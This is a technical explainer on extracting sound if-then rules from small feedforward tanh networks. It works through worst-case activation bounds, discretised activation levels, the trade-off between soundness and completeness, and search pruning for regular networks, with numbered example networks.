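# Discretised hidden activations in neural networks: worst-case bounds, sound rule extraction and lost completeness

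## Networks, rules and the meaning of soundness

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into statements that people can read and reason with, such as "if the first input is true, the output is true". *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the idea to the end of the 1980s, and *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) classifies 132 methods for applying it to networks and other learned predictors. People still extract rules for much the same reason, which is that a network stores what it has learned in its weights, and nobody can tell from a list of weights what the network will do on an untried input.

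Rules extracted from a network are useful only if they are true of it. Hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output, make this hard to guarantee because their values can lie anywhere in a continuous range. One remedy is to discretise these values, replacing each with one of a few levels, such as "active" and "inactive", and calculating with the least favourable value that the level allows. Rules derived this way hold for every input they cover, but many true rules can no longer be derived.

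### A network small enough to write out

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common activation function is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. With inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ji}$ and bias $b_j$, hidden unit $j$ then has the activation

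$$h_j = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

and the output unit repeats the calculation with the hidden activations as its inputs. Tanh rises throughout, so a larger sum always gives a larger activation. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, assume that no activation function in their survey ever falls, and worst-case calculations lean on this heavily.

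Take two inputs, a and b, each either −1 (false) or 1 (true). Let there be two hidden units, h₁ = tanh(0.3a) and h₂ = tanh(2b), and let the output be tanh(2h₁ + h₂ + 0.8), with a positive output counting as true. The whole behaviour of this network fits in four rows:

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.29 | −0.96 | −0.63 | false |
| −1 | 1 | −0.29 | 0.96 | 0.83 | true |
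| 1 | −1 | 0.29 | −0.96 | 0.40 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.98 | true |

So the network computes "a or b". A rule about it is a statement that if certain inputs or units have given values, another unit has a given value. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the network's output N(x). A rule holds only if it is true for every input. "If a is true, the output is true" holds, because the output is true in both rows with a = 1, the only rows that could break the rule. "If a is false, the output is false" fails, because the output is true when a = −1 and b = 1.

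A set of rules is sound when every rule in it holds for the network on every input the rule covers. A sound set cannot contradict itself, because the network gives only one output for each input and every rule that applies must match it. For example, the rules "if b is true, the output is true" and "if a is false, the output is false" contradict each other when a is false and b is true, so at least one of them must be wrong, and this can be shown without running the network.

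Soundness is easy to achieve, since even an empty set of rules is sound. Completeness is harder. A set of rules is complete when everything that is true of the network and expressible in the rule language follows from the set. Three rules are enough here: if a is true, the output is true; if b is true, the output is true; if both are false, the output is false. Without the second rule, the set is still sound, but the output for a = −1 and b = 1 no longer follows from it. A complete set can omit the fact that the output is 0.40 in one row and 0.98 in another, because rules in terms of true and false cannot express it.

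The coverage of an incomplete rule set is the share of the inputs with a given output for which some extracted rule predicts that output. "If a is true, the output is true" covers two of the three rows with a true output, or 67%, and none of the rows with a false one. On realistic problems, the last part of coverage takes many rules. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun extracted provable rules from a network that modelled a robot arm, to separate joint positions that would hit the table from safe ones. He measured coverage by volume, over safe and unsafe positions together. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, 1,000 rules covered 61.6%, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%. His rules were boxes and the boundary was curved, so no finite number of them could have covered the whole space.

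Fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which the rules and the network agree. Calculating it requires a prediction for every input, so a rule set that leaves some inputs open needs a default. The default is usually "false", because the standard reading of a logic program treats whatever the clauses do not derive as false. With that default, "if a is true, the output is true" agrees with the network on three of the four rows, a fidelity of 75%. The one disagreement comes entirely from the default, which amounts to adding the unsound rule "if a is false, the output is false". A tester who tried only the other three rows would measure a fidelity of 100%.

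Accuracy is the share of test examples that the rules classify correctly, regardless of the network's output. Zhou points out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Where the network is wrong, a rule that copies the mistake increases fidelity but reduces accuracy. Similar accuracies do not establish high fidelity either. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. On test data, their network was right 95.7% of the time and their extracted rules 95.9%. If the network and the rules were never wrong on the same case, they would disagree on 8.4% of the cases.

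### Why listing the inputs is not enough

For two inputs, the table covers every case. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, use the term full exploration for the general procedure of feeding every combination of inputs to the network and writing down a rule for each true output. With binary inputs, the rules capture the network's behaviour completely, but the number of combinations doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs give 1,048,576 combinations. A computer can still run a small network that many times, but the procedure can produce too many rules for anyone to read. At 60 inputs, a machine that tried a million combinations a second would need about 36,500 years. If the inputs can be any number in a range, the combinations cannot all be listed, and Liu and colleagues warn that a network with good results on a large sample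 may still go wrong on other inputs.

The rules from full exploration are also longer than necessary because each one mentions every input. *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks* (Mayer-Eichberger, 2006) gives the example of a network whose output is on unless its three inputs all agree. Full exploration produces six rules with three conditions each, but three rules with two conditions each would give the same output.

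The obvious way to save work is to go through the network one unit at a time, finding what turns each hidden unit on and which hidden units turn the output on, then combining the results. Continuous activations make the results hard to combine. If a rule for h₁ concludes only that "h₁ is positive", its contribution to the output's sum, 2h₁, could be anything between 0 and 2. In the example the contribution is 0.58, but the rule omits this value, which can determine whether the output is positive. Keeping the exact activations doesn't solve the problem, because a hidden unit with 20 binary inputs can take up to 1,048,576 different values, which brings back the long list that the unit-by-unit method was meant to avoid.

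### Extraction from inside and from outside

Decompositional extraction derives rules for each unit or subnetwork and then joins them. Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and full exploration is the simplest example. Zhou takes these terms from a 1995 classification by Andrews and colleagues, which also has an "eclectic" class for methods that combine the two.

A pedagogical method must either try every input or use a sample, which by itself guarantees nothing about the other inputs. Decompositional methods run faster but, as Mayer-Eichberger notes, often lose soundness or completeness. Some of their designers choose which one to lose. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 1998) keeps soundness and drops completeness for networks in general. The systematic review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward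 Neural Networks* (2023) identifies the size of the search as the major problem with methods that test combinations of inputs to each unit.

The distinction between pedagogical and decompositional extraction is less clear than the names suggest. Zhou classifies Thrun's method as pedagogical because its rules map inputs directly to outputs. Yet Thrun proves those rules by using the weights to pass intervals through the hidden layers. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) defines decompositional methods as those that use a network's parameters and pedagogical methods as those that use its behaviour, which arguably makes Thrun's method decompositional. For soundness, the label matters less than whether the reasoning allows for every hidden activation that can occur.

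### The assumption that units are on or off

Early decompositional methods mostly avoided the problem of continuous activations by assuming that every unit is either maximally active or inactive. Towell and Shavlik (1993) state this assumption in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* and note that most extraction methods share it. Their units use the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, so each link carries either its full weight or nothing. Extraction then becomes a search for sets of links with enough combined weight to turn the unit on, whatever the remaining links carry. In one example, a unit has three links with equal positive weights and a fourth with the same weight but a minus sign, and it reduces to the rule "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A".

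Towell and Shavlik consider the assumption mild, because a steeper logistic function pushes activations towards the two ends. In the four-row network, however, rounding changes an output. For a = −1 and b = 1, the hidden activations are −0.29 and 0.96. Rounding them to −1 and 1 gives an output sum of −2 + 1 + 0.8 = −0.2, which means false, although the network's actual output is true. Reasoning with the rounded values therefore yields the rule that fails, "if a is false, the output is false".

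Making the activation function steeper makes the rule correct, but only for the altered network. Multiplying the sums inside both hidden units by five moves h₁ from −0.29 to −0.91 and lowers the output sum for the same input from 1.18 to about −0.01, so the output becomes false. Towell and Shavlik's main method has a similar effect. They average groups of similar weights, make the activation function steeper and retrain the biases before writing down the rules, which re-express the altered network exactly. They write that extracted rules can err against the original network by both omission and commission, and they attribute these errors mainly to the many small weights that the rules leave out.

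Alexander and Mozer gave the clearest early warning about activations in the middle of the range. They match each unit's weights to a template for a rule of the form "at least n of these m conditions hold". In a template every weight is p, −p or 0, and the bias is (1 + m − 2n)p. When inputs are exactly −1 or 1 and k of the m conditions hold, the unit's weighted sum comes to

$$(2k - m)\,p + (1 + m - 2n)\,p = (2k - 2n + 1)\,p$$

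This is an odd multiple of p, so it is always at least p away from zero. A large p keeps the unit near one end of its range, but a small p leaves it in the nearly straight middle part of the sigmoid (the S-shaped curve of functions like tanh). They warn that the next layer then does not receive the true-or-false values that its rule depends on.

For example, the template "1 of {a}" with p = 0.3 matches the weights of unit h₁ perfectly, so the fitting error that Alexander and Mozer also calculate would be 0%, but the unit's activation never gets beyond ±0.29. In their four simple logic problems, the average p ranged from 2.72 to 6.15, and the rules classified every pattern correctly. This is decent evidence that the assumption holds for small networks trained on clean logical functions. Thrun doubted that it holds much beyond them, since a network that spreads its information over many hidden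 units typically has no single unit that stands for a clear logical entity. Levels with worst-case values do not need the assumption, because they allow for every activation in a range instead of rounding it to the end of the range.

### Three uses of the word "sound"

Papers on this subject use "sound" for quite different properties. A set of rules is sound, in the sense defined above, if every rule holds on every input it covers.

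Liu and colleagues apply the word "sound" to a verifier, a program that takes a network and a proposed property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the program returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and is always right when it returns "violated". The two senses of soundness are connected in that running a sound verifier on candidate rules and keeping only those that pass produces a sound set of rules. A complete verifier does not guarantee a complete set of rules, because it only judges the candidates it is given, and those that pass may be a small part of what is true.

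Odense and d'Avila Garcez use "soundness" for an average. Over a set I of test inputs, they measure

$$E(R) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x \in I} |R(x) - N(x)|$$

where R(x) is the rule's prediction and N(x) the network's, each 0 or 1. This is one minus fidelity under another name, and it can disagree with the guarantee even when the test set contains every possible input. Their own illustration has a unit with two inputs that are 0 or 1, weights of 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 1. The weighted sum is never below 0.5, so the unit is always on. They consider the rule "the unit is on if x₁ is 1 or x₂ is 0" and find an error of 0.25. Read as an if-then statement, that rule has no exceptions at all. The error comes from the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where the condition is not met and their measure takes the rule to predict "off".

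The meanings of "completeness" and "fidelity" vary in a similar way. Wurm gave his own versions new names because other work often uses these words for agreement with the training data, whereas he meant agreement with the network. From here on, "sound" means that every rule holds for the network itself on every input the rule covers, including untested inputs.

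## Computing a guaranteed bound from activation levels

A rule holds for every input if, whenever its conditions are met, the output unit's weighted sum cannot fall below the value that makes the output true. This can be proved using activation levels instead of exact hidden activations. A hidden unit counts as active when its activation is at least a chosen threshold, A_min. The calculation can then rely on an activation of at least A_min from each active unit, but cannot assume a higher value.

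D'Avila Garcez (2005), in *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, explains why an approximate bound would not be enough. In the systems he describes, an expert reviews the extracted rules and may feed them back into the network as knowledge for further training. D'Avila Garcez therefore requires a proof that the network encodes each extracted rule. In one of his applications, fault diagnosis in power plants, the network detects a fault quickly and the extracted rules explain it later, so a false rule could give the engineers the wrong reason for the fault.

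### The worst-case inequality

Write the output as

$$o = \tanh(S), \qquad S = \sum_i w_i h_i + b$$

where the $h_i$ are the hidden activations, and let $T$ be the activation at or above which the output counts as true. Because tanh always rises, $o \ge T$ exactly when $S \ge \operatorname{atanh}(T)$. Here atanh is the inverse of tanh and gives the sum that produces a given activation:

$$\operatorname{atanh}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+T}{1-T}$$

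For $T = 0.5$ this is half the logarithm of 3, or about 0.549.

Suppose for the moment that every weight is positive. The candidate rule is "if all the units in the set K are active, the output is true". The other hidden units form the set F. They are free, which means that the rule leaves their levels open and they may take any activation. The rule is sound if

$$A_{\min}\sum_{i \in K} w_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in F} w_i \;+\; b \;\ge\; \operatorname{atanh}(T)$$

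To prove this, take any input on which every unit in K is active. Each of these units has $h_i \ge A_{\min}$ and a positive weight, so it contributes at least $w_i A_{\min}$ to the sum. Each free unit has $h_i > -1$, because tanh is always above $-1$, so it contributes more than $-w_i$. Adding these contributions and the bias shows that $S$ is at least the left-hand side. If the left-hand side reaches $\operatorname{atanh}(T)$, so does $S$, and the output is at least $T$. The input was arbitrary, so the rule has no exceptions.

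The proof also requires no assumptions about the training data or about how the earlier layers produce the hidden activations. It holds for continuous inputs too.

This is the best bound available from the activation levels alone. If the left-hand side is less than $\operatorname{atanh}(T)$, setting every active unit to exactly A_min and every free unit close enough to −1 satisfies the rule's conditions but makes the output false. However, there may be no real input that produces these activations, so a rule that fails the test may still be true.

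The calculation is a small change to an old one. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) describes the original decompositional techniques as comparing sums of positive and negative weights with a unit's threshold. Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger, in *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, make this comparison for units whose activation is exactly −1 or 1. They replace the bias with a threshold θ, which is the bias with its sign reversed, so a unit turns on when its weighted inputs sum to at least θ. For positive weights, the "minimal input" of a set of active units is the sum of their weights minus the weights of all the other units. They call the set a coalition if its minimal input is at least θ. Setting A_min to 1 in the inequality above gives the same sum.

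One of their units has incoming weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5 and a threshold of 4. The two units with weights 3 and 5 form a coalition because they guarantee a sum of 8 − 3 = 5, which exceeds the threshold. The three units with weights 1, 2 and 5 form another for the same reason. If all the units are tanh units and "active" means at least 0.5, the sum has to reach 4 + 0.549 = 4.549, but either coalition guarantees only 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1. Only all four units together still work, guaranteeing 5.5. This stricter requirement is correct for these ranges, since an active unit's activation can be as low as 0.5.

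### A worked example: Network 1

Network 1 has three inputs, A, B and C, each −1 (false) or 1 (true). Its two hidden units and its output are

$$n_1 = \tanh(A + B - 1), \quad n_2 = \tanh(B + C - 1), \quad o = \tanh(2n_1 + 2n_2 + 1.2)$$

An output of at least 0.5 counts as true, so the output's sum has to reach 0.549. There are only eight inputs, which makes it possible to compare the guarantees with what the network does:

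| A | B | C | n₁ | n₂ | Output's sum | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.995 | −0.995 | −2.78 | false |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.995 | −0.762 | −2.31 | false |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.762 | −0.762 | −1.85 | false |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.762 | 0.762 | 1.20 | true |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.762 | −0.995 | −2.31 | false |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.762 | −0.762 | −1.85 | false |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.762 | −0.762 | 1.20 | true |
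| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 4.25 | true |

The network is true on three inputs, and a person reading the table would write "B, and at least one of A and C".

The calculation starts with the hidden units, whose inputs are exactly −1 or 1, so a true input contributes its full weight. With A_min set to 0.5, n₁ is active only if A + B − 1 is at least 0.549. If only A is known to be true, the worst case is B = −1, which gives a sum of −1. If A and B are both true, the sum is 1. This proves "if A and B are true, n₁ is active", and the same calculation proves "if B and C are true, n₂ is active".

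At the output, suppose that n₁ is active and n₂ is free. The guaranteed sum is

$$2(0.5) - 2(1) + 1.2 = 0.2$$

which is less than 0.549, so n₁ alone proves nothing. Neither does n₂ alone, because the two weights are equal. If both are active, the guaranteed sum is 2(0.5) + 2(0.5) + 1.2 = 3.2, which is ample. The only rule for a true output is therefore "if n₁ and n₂ are active, o is true", and replacing the hidden units with their own conditions turns it into "if A, B and C are true, o is true".

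This rule is sound, but it covers only one of the three true inputs. On each of the other two, one hidden unit is active and the real sum is 1.20, more than twice what is required to activate the output. The guaranteed sum is 1.0 lower, which is too low for the rule to cover them. A somewhat higher activity threshold would recover both inputs.

### Negative weights and more than two levels

A negative weight reverses which activation is least favourable. If a unit has weight −2, its contribution is smallest when its activation is highest, so the calculation has to use the top of the range. A negatively weighted unit helps to turn the output on only when it is inactive, and to rely on that, a rule needs a second threshold, A_max, at or below which a unit counts as inactive. With the symmetric choice A_max = −A_min, the least contributions are these:

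| Level of the unit | Range of activations | Least contribution if w > 0 | Least contribution if w < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | A_min to 1 | w × A_min | −\|w\| |
| Inactive | −1 to −A_min | −w | \|w\| × A_min |
| Free | −1 to 1 | −w | −\|w\| |

Four of the six entries are no better than the unit's worst-case contribution when its level is unspecified. Requiring a positively weighted unit to be inactive, or a negatively weighted one to be active, does not help a rule for a true output, so such conditions can be dropped before the search begins.

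Mayer-Eichberger handles negative weights by giving each unit a second symbol, which means that the unit is off and has a weight of the opposite sign. All the relevant weights are then positive, so a single formula is enough. For tanh units this relabelling is exact as long as the two thresholds are symmetric, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). It fails for the logistic units of Towell and Shavlik, whose activations run from 0 to 1, because a free unit with a positive weight contributes at least 0, while one with a negative weight can subtract its full weight.

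A formula in terms of ranges covers all these cases, and any number of levels. Let the rule restrict unit $i$ to activations between a lower end $l_i$ and an upper end $u_i$. Then

$$S \;\ge\; \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i\, l_i \;+\; \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\, u_i \;+\; b$$

The earlier proof applies, with one case for each sign of the weight. For a positive weight, $h_i \ge l_i$ gives $w_i h_i \ge w_i l_i$. For a negative weight, $h_i \le u_i$ gives $w_i h_i \ge w_i u_i$, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. A free unit has the range from −1 to 1.

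An example from Mayer-Eichberger's thesis shows negative weights and the use of a third level. A unit has weights of −0.5, −0.6 and 1.1 from units p, q and r, and its threshold is 0.7. If all activations are −1 or 1, "p off and r on" is enough to turn the unit on whatever the value of q, since 0.5 + 1.1 − 0.6 = 1.0. "q off and r on" is also enough, since 0.6 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 1.2. Suppose instead that activations fall in ranges, where "off" means at most −0.8 and "on" means at least 0.8, and that the unit's activation only has to be non-negative, which keeps the required sum at 0.7. The second rule still holds, since it guarantees a sum of 0.48 + 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.86. The first no longer holds, because it guarantees only 0.40 + 0.88 − 0.6 = 0.68, slightly below the threshold.

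The miss occurs because q has a negative weight and might be as high as 1. Suppose a middle level is added for activations between −0.8 and 0.8. If q is in that level, it is at most 0.8 and the guaranteed sum becomes 0.40 + 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.80, so "p off, q in the middle and r on" is a sound rule. This condition could not be expressed with only two levels and a gap between them.

Odense calls the error from mapping continuous activations onto discrete ones "compression error". He notes that a finer partition reduces this error but adds variables to consider when forming rules. If every calculation uses the least favourable end of a range, compression error can still make a bound too conservative, so that the extraction misses true rules, but it cannot make the extraction accept a false one.

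Exchanging the two ends gives an upper bound on the sum:

$$S \;\le\; \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i\, u_i \;+\; \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\, l_i \;+\; b$$

If the upper bound is below $\operatorname{atanh}(T)$, the output is certainly false. In Network 1, with "inactive" meaning at most −0.5, one inactive hidden unit gives an upper bound of 2(−0.5) + 2(1) + 1.2 = 2.2, which is too high to show that the output is false. Two inactive units give 2(−0.5) + 2(−0.5) + 1.2 = −0.8, so the output is false. n₁ is inactive if A or B is false, because its sum is then at most −1, and n₂ is inactive if B or C is false, for the same reason. Together, these results give the rules "if B is false, o is false" and "if A and C are false, o is false".

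Those two rules cover all five false inputs, but at the same levels the method covers only one of the three true inputs. No rule covers the other two, and the usual default of "false" would be wrong for both. The difference in coverage comes from the output's bias of 1.2 and where the real sums lie, and another network could easily show the reverse.

### Why a free unit has to count as −1

Subtracting the full weight of every free unit looks wasteful. If "inactive" means an activation of at most −0.5, it is tempting to suppose that a free unit will be at 0.5 or −0.5 and to subtract only half its weight. Network 2 shows what goes wrong. It has two inputs and no negative weights:

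$$n_1 = \tanh(0.6A), \quad n_2 = \tanh(3C), \quad o = \tanh(2n_1 + 2n_2 + 0.6)$$

As before, a true output needs a sum of 0.549. With A = 1, the first hidden unit has an activation of 0.537, so it is active at A_min = 0.5. The next step is to check whether an active first unit guarantees a true output when n₂ is free.

| Value for n₁ | Value for n₂ | Output's sum | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.6 | true |
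| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | true |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.4 | no rule |
| 0.537 (actual, A = 1) | −0.995 (actual, C = −1) | −0.316 | false |

The first two rows both lead to the rule "if A is true, o is true". The last row refutes it, because the network's output is about −0.31 at A = 1 and C = −1. Rounding to ±1 almost doubles n₁'s real activation. Using ±0.5 is about right for n₁ but halves n₂'s negative contribution. Both give the same sum because the weights are equal. For any value v, 2v − 2v + 0.6 is 0.6, so no symmetric pair of values would have exposed the problem.

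Only the third row follows the worst-case inequality, and the false rule disappears there. The remaining rule is "if A and C are true, o is true", with a guaranteed sum of 2.6. Network 2 ignores A and outputs true whenever C is true, so this rule covers one of the two inputs for which the network outputs true. The shorter rule "if C is true, o is true" would be correct, but it is not extracted because n₂ alone guarantees a sum of only −0.4.

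A low value of −0.6 would also have blocked the false rule in Network 2, since 1 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, but no value between −1 and −0.5 is safe for every network. For example, −0.9 fails if Network 2 is changed so that n₁ = tanh(0.55A) and the output's bias is 1.35. With n₁ active, the supposed guarantee is 1 − 1.8 + 1.35 = 0.55, just enough for the rule. But at A = 1 and C = −1, n₁ is 0.5005 and n₂ is still −0.995, so the real sum is 0.36 and the output is false.

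The same construction gives a counterexample to any proposed value −c with c less than 1. We give n₂ a weight large enough to take its activation below −c, let n₁ be barely active, and choose the bias so that the supposed guarantee only just reaches the required sum. The real sum then falls short. If all we know about a unit is that it uses tanh, −1 is the highest safe value.

A unit's own weights may give tighter limits on its activation. In Network 2, n₂ depends only on C and cannot go below tanh(−3) = −0.995, so −0.995 would be a safe low value for it. Calculating such limits is the first step towards passing intervals through a whole network, as Thrun did.

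### Replacing ±1 with two thresholds

Bader and colleagues considered almost the same shortcut that fails in Network 2. Their main algorithm is sound and complete for units whose activations are always −1 or 1, and they wanted to extend it to tanh units. One of their two proposals keeps the algorithm but replaces 1 with a threshold a_min, above which a unit counts as active, and −1 with a threshold a_max, below which it counts as inactive. They wrote that they believed this would preserve soundness, and left completeness for later work.

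The belief is wrong as worded. With a_min = 0.5 and a_max = −0.5, the proposal gives the second row of the table for Network 2 and so accepts the false rule "if A is true, o is true". An active unit has an activation of at least a_min, so a_min is the right value for a lower bound. An inactive unit has an activation of at most a_max, so substituting a_max uses the most favourable inactive value where the proof requires the least favourable.

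Restricting the proposal to networks in which every unit is clearly active or clearly inactive would not make it sound. In Network 2, the hidden activations are ±0.537 and ±0.995, and only the output of −0.31 falls between the thresholds. Raising the two output weights from 2 to 3 puts every unit at or beyond ±0.5 on all four inputs. The proposal still computes 0.6 and predicts "active", but at A = 1 and C = −1 the real sum is −0.77 and the output is −0.65, so the extracted rule is false.

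The paper's second problem is a wrong sign, probably a typo. For the output to reach a_min, the sum of the weighted inputs minus the threshold θ must be at least i_min, which is 0.549 here. The weighted inputs must therefore add up to at least θ + i_min, but the paper gives θ − i_min. In Network 2, θ is −0.6, so the correct minimum is −0.051 and the printed one is −1.149. With n₁ active and n₂ at its correct low value of −1, the weighted inputs are guaranteed to add up to at least 1 − 2 = −1. This is below the correct minimum but above the printed one, so the wrong sign would still allow the false rule even after the low value was corrected.

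None of this undermines Bader and colleagues' result for ±1 units or their experiments, which used the other proposal. After some rounds of training, they doubled all the weights, and they stopped training once a doubling did not significantly increase the network's error. At that point activations were close to −1 or 1, so they treated the units as binary. They credit the two-threshold idea to the 2001 journal article by d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, who report a soundness proof for their own extraction method. The counterexample applies to the substitution Bader and colleagues describe and does not show a fault in that proof.

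Changing a few values makes the algorithm's sums equal the worst-case bounds proved above. To prove that a unit is active, the repaired algorithm counts each positively weighted unit as a_min if the rule requires it to be active and as −1 otherwise, and the sum must reach θ + i_min. To prove that a unit is inactive, it counts the units required to be inactive as a_max and the free ones as 1 instead of a_min, and the sum of the weighted inputs must be at most θ plus the inverse tanh of a_max.

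## Searching for rules and joining them across layers

The worst-case inequality tests one candidate rule at a time. If a rule can either require a hidden unit to be active or leave it free, an output with 20 hidden units has 1,048,576 candidates. Any rule that passes still refers to hidden units, which mean nothing to a person who sees only the inputs. Extraction therefore needs a search that skips most candidates and a way to replace hidden units with conditions on the inputs. In 1998 d'Avila Garcez and colleagues bypassed the hidden units where the weights allowed it and otherwise split the network up. Bader and colleagues always work unit by unit, which loses no rules when the units are exactly on or off.

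### Putting the inputs in order

Suppose that switching an input from false to true, with the others unchanged, never lowers the output. For two input vectors u and v, write u ≤ v if every input that is true in u is also true in v. Then

$$u \le v \;\Rightarrow\; N(u) \le N(v)$$

because switching inputs to true one at a time leads from u to v, and no step lowers the output. The order is only partial. The vector in which only A is true is neither above nor below the one in which only B is true.

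D'Avila Garcez and colleagues define a partial order on the input vectors, which Mayer-Eichberger describes as an ordering by subsets, and use it to prune their search. The order saves work because one run of the network can determine the output for many inputs. If the output is true for u, it is true for every vector above u, and if it is not true for v, it is not true for any vector below v.

If an input only ever lowers the output, the order can be reversed for that input, with "false" as its favourable value. An input that can both raise and lower the output is a problem. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for what they call regular networks, and Mayer-Eichberger notes that this restricts the structure of the weights. A condition on the signs of the weights is enough to guarantee a usable order. Each path from an input to the output has a sign,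 which is the product of the signs of the weights along it. If all the paths from an input have the same sign, that input can push the output in only one direction. If this is true of every input, the order holds and the network can be treated as regular.

Network 1 passes easily, because all its weights are positive. Four runs settle all eight inputs:

| Inputs set to true | Output's sum | Read as | Vectors settled |
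|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | −1.85 | false | A and C; A alone; C alone; none |
| B | −1.85 | false | B alone |
| A and B | 1.20 | true | A and B; all three |
| B and C | 1.20 | true | B and C |

At least four runs are needed. The result for "A and C", for example, could be inferred only from a false output higher in the order, but the only vector above it gives a true output.

Each lowest true vector gives a rule whose conditions are its true inputs: "if A and B are true, o is true" and "if B and C are true, o is true". Together the rules cover all three true vectors, whereas the calculation with activation levels covered only one. The highest false vectors give the rules for a false output in the same way. Network 2 needs only two runs. Its output is false when only A is true and true when only C is true, so the single rule is "if C is true, o is true". The calculation with activation levels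 could not establish this rule either.

A rule from a lowest true vector u covers u and the vectors above it. The order makes the output true for all of them, so the rule is sound. For completeness, we can start from any input with a true output and switch its favourable values to unfavourable ones until no further switch would keep the output true. The result is a lowest true vector, and its rule covers the original input. The same argument applies to any true rule with unnecessary conditions. If we set every input that the rule does not mention to its unfavourable value, the output must still be true, so the rule follows from one already on the list.

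Each query in this procedure runs the real network and uses its continuous hidden activations directly, without discretised levels, so the activations' continuous range causes no problem.

The first of the method's two limits is the number of queries it needs. If a network computes "at least 10 of 20 inputs are true", the search has to find 184,756 lowest true vectors and 167,960 highest false ones. That is about a third of the queries that full exploration would need, but it still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

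The other limit is that few networks are regular by chance. If the signs of the weights were random, an input connected to five hidden units would have five agreeing paths one time in 16, and ten such inputs would all have agreeing paths in about one network in 1.1 trillion. Training does not pick signs at random, and networks trained on a task in which each input has an obvious direction should be regular much more often. But a single stray sign is enough to stop a network with many hidden units from being regular.

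### Shortening the list

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues pair the pruning rules with simplification rules, which reduce the number of rules after the search has found them. The most basic is subsumption. The rule "if A, B and C are true, o is true" is redundant given "if A and B are true, o is true", because every input that meets the longer rule's conditions also meets the shorter one's.

Lehmann and colleagues build subsumption into the search by going through sets of true inputs from smallest to largest. When a set makes the output true, their algorithm adds it as a rule unless a rule already on the list has a subset of its conditions. In Network 1 it would add "A and B" and "B and C", then skip "A, B and C".

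They also prove that, if the rules contain no negation, exactly one list has no such redundancies, and it is the shortest possible. Odense shows that binary feedforward networks with positive weights correspond to logic programs without negation. A regular network in which some inputs have a negative effect can be put in the same form by renaming those inputs, so that "not A" becomes a symbol of its own. The list without redundancies for a regular network therefore does not depend on the order in which the search visits the candidates.

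### Inputs that push both ways

Bader and colleagues use a small network of threshold units, whose activations are always −1 or 1, as their running example. The inputs A and B feed four hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Weight from A | Weight from B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 5 | −3 | 4 |
| F | 2 | 1 | −4 |

The output unit G receives C, D, E and F with weights 1, 2, 3 and 5 and has a threshold of 4. G is on when exactly one of A and B is true. A raises G's input through C, E and F but lowers it through D, so the network is not regular.

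Pruning by the order would produce false rules here. G is on when only A is true, so if B counted as an upward input, the order would imply, without a query, that G is also on when both inputs are true, but it is off. If B counted as a downward input, the order would wrongly imply that G is on when neither input is true, because G is on when only B is.

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues show that a non-regular network can always be split into regular subnetworks. They apply the method for regular networks to each subnetwork and then combine the results. Such a split always exists because a single unit with its incoming weights is regular. Each input reaches the unit by only one path, so increasing that input can move the unit's activation in only one direction.

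When a network is split, the inputs to the lower part are still −1 or 1, and a query can establish whether a hidden unit reaches the activity threshold. The inputs to the upper part are the hidden activations, which can take any value in their range. Querying every value is impossible, so the rules for this part have to use discretised activation levels.

The order also determines which values a query should use. If the output unit has positive weights, the lowest hidden vector that meets a rule's conditions has every required unit at A_min and every free unit at −1. If the output is true for this vector, it is true for every hidden vector above it, including those with intermediate continuous values. The worst-case inequality therefore amounts to one query at this lowest vector.

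Joining rules from the two parts keeps soundness because it only chains implications. If certain inputs guarantee that n₁ is active, and an active n₁ guarantees a true output, then those inputs guarantee a true output. Completeness requires the converse as well. Whenever the output is true, the rules for the upper part must be able to derive it from the hidden levels, and the rules for the lower part must be able to derive those levels from the inputs. In their 1998 report, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues write that their way of combining the rule sets keeps soundness and that they "have to drop completeness".

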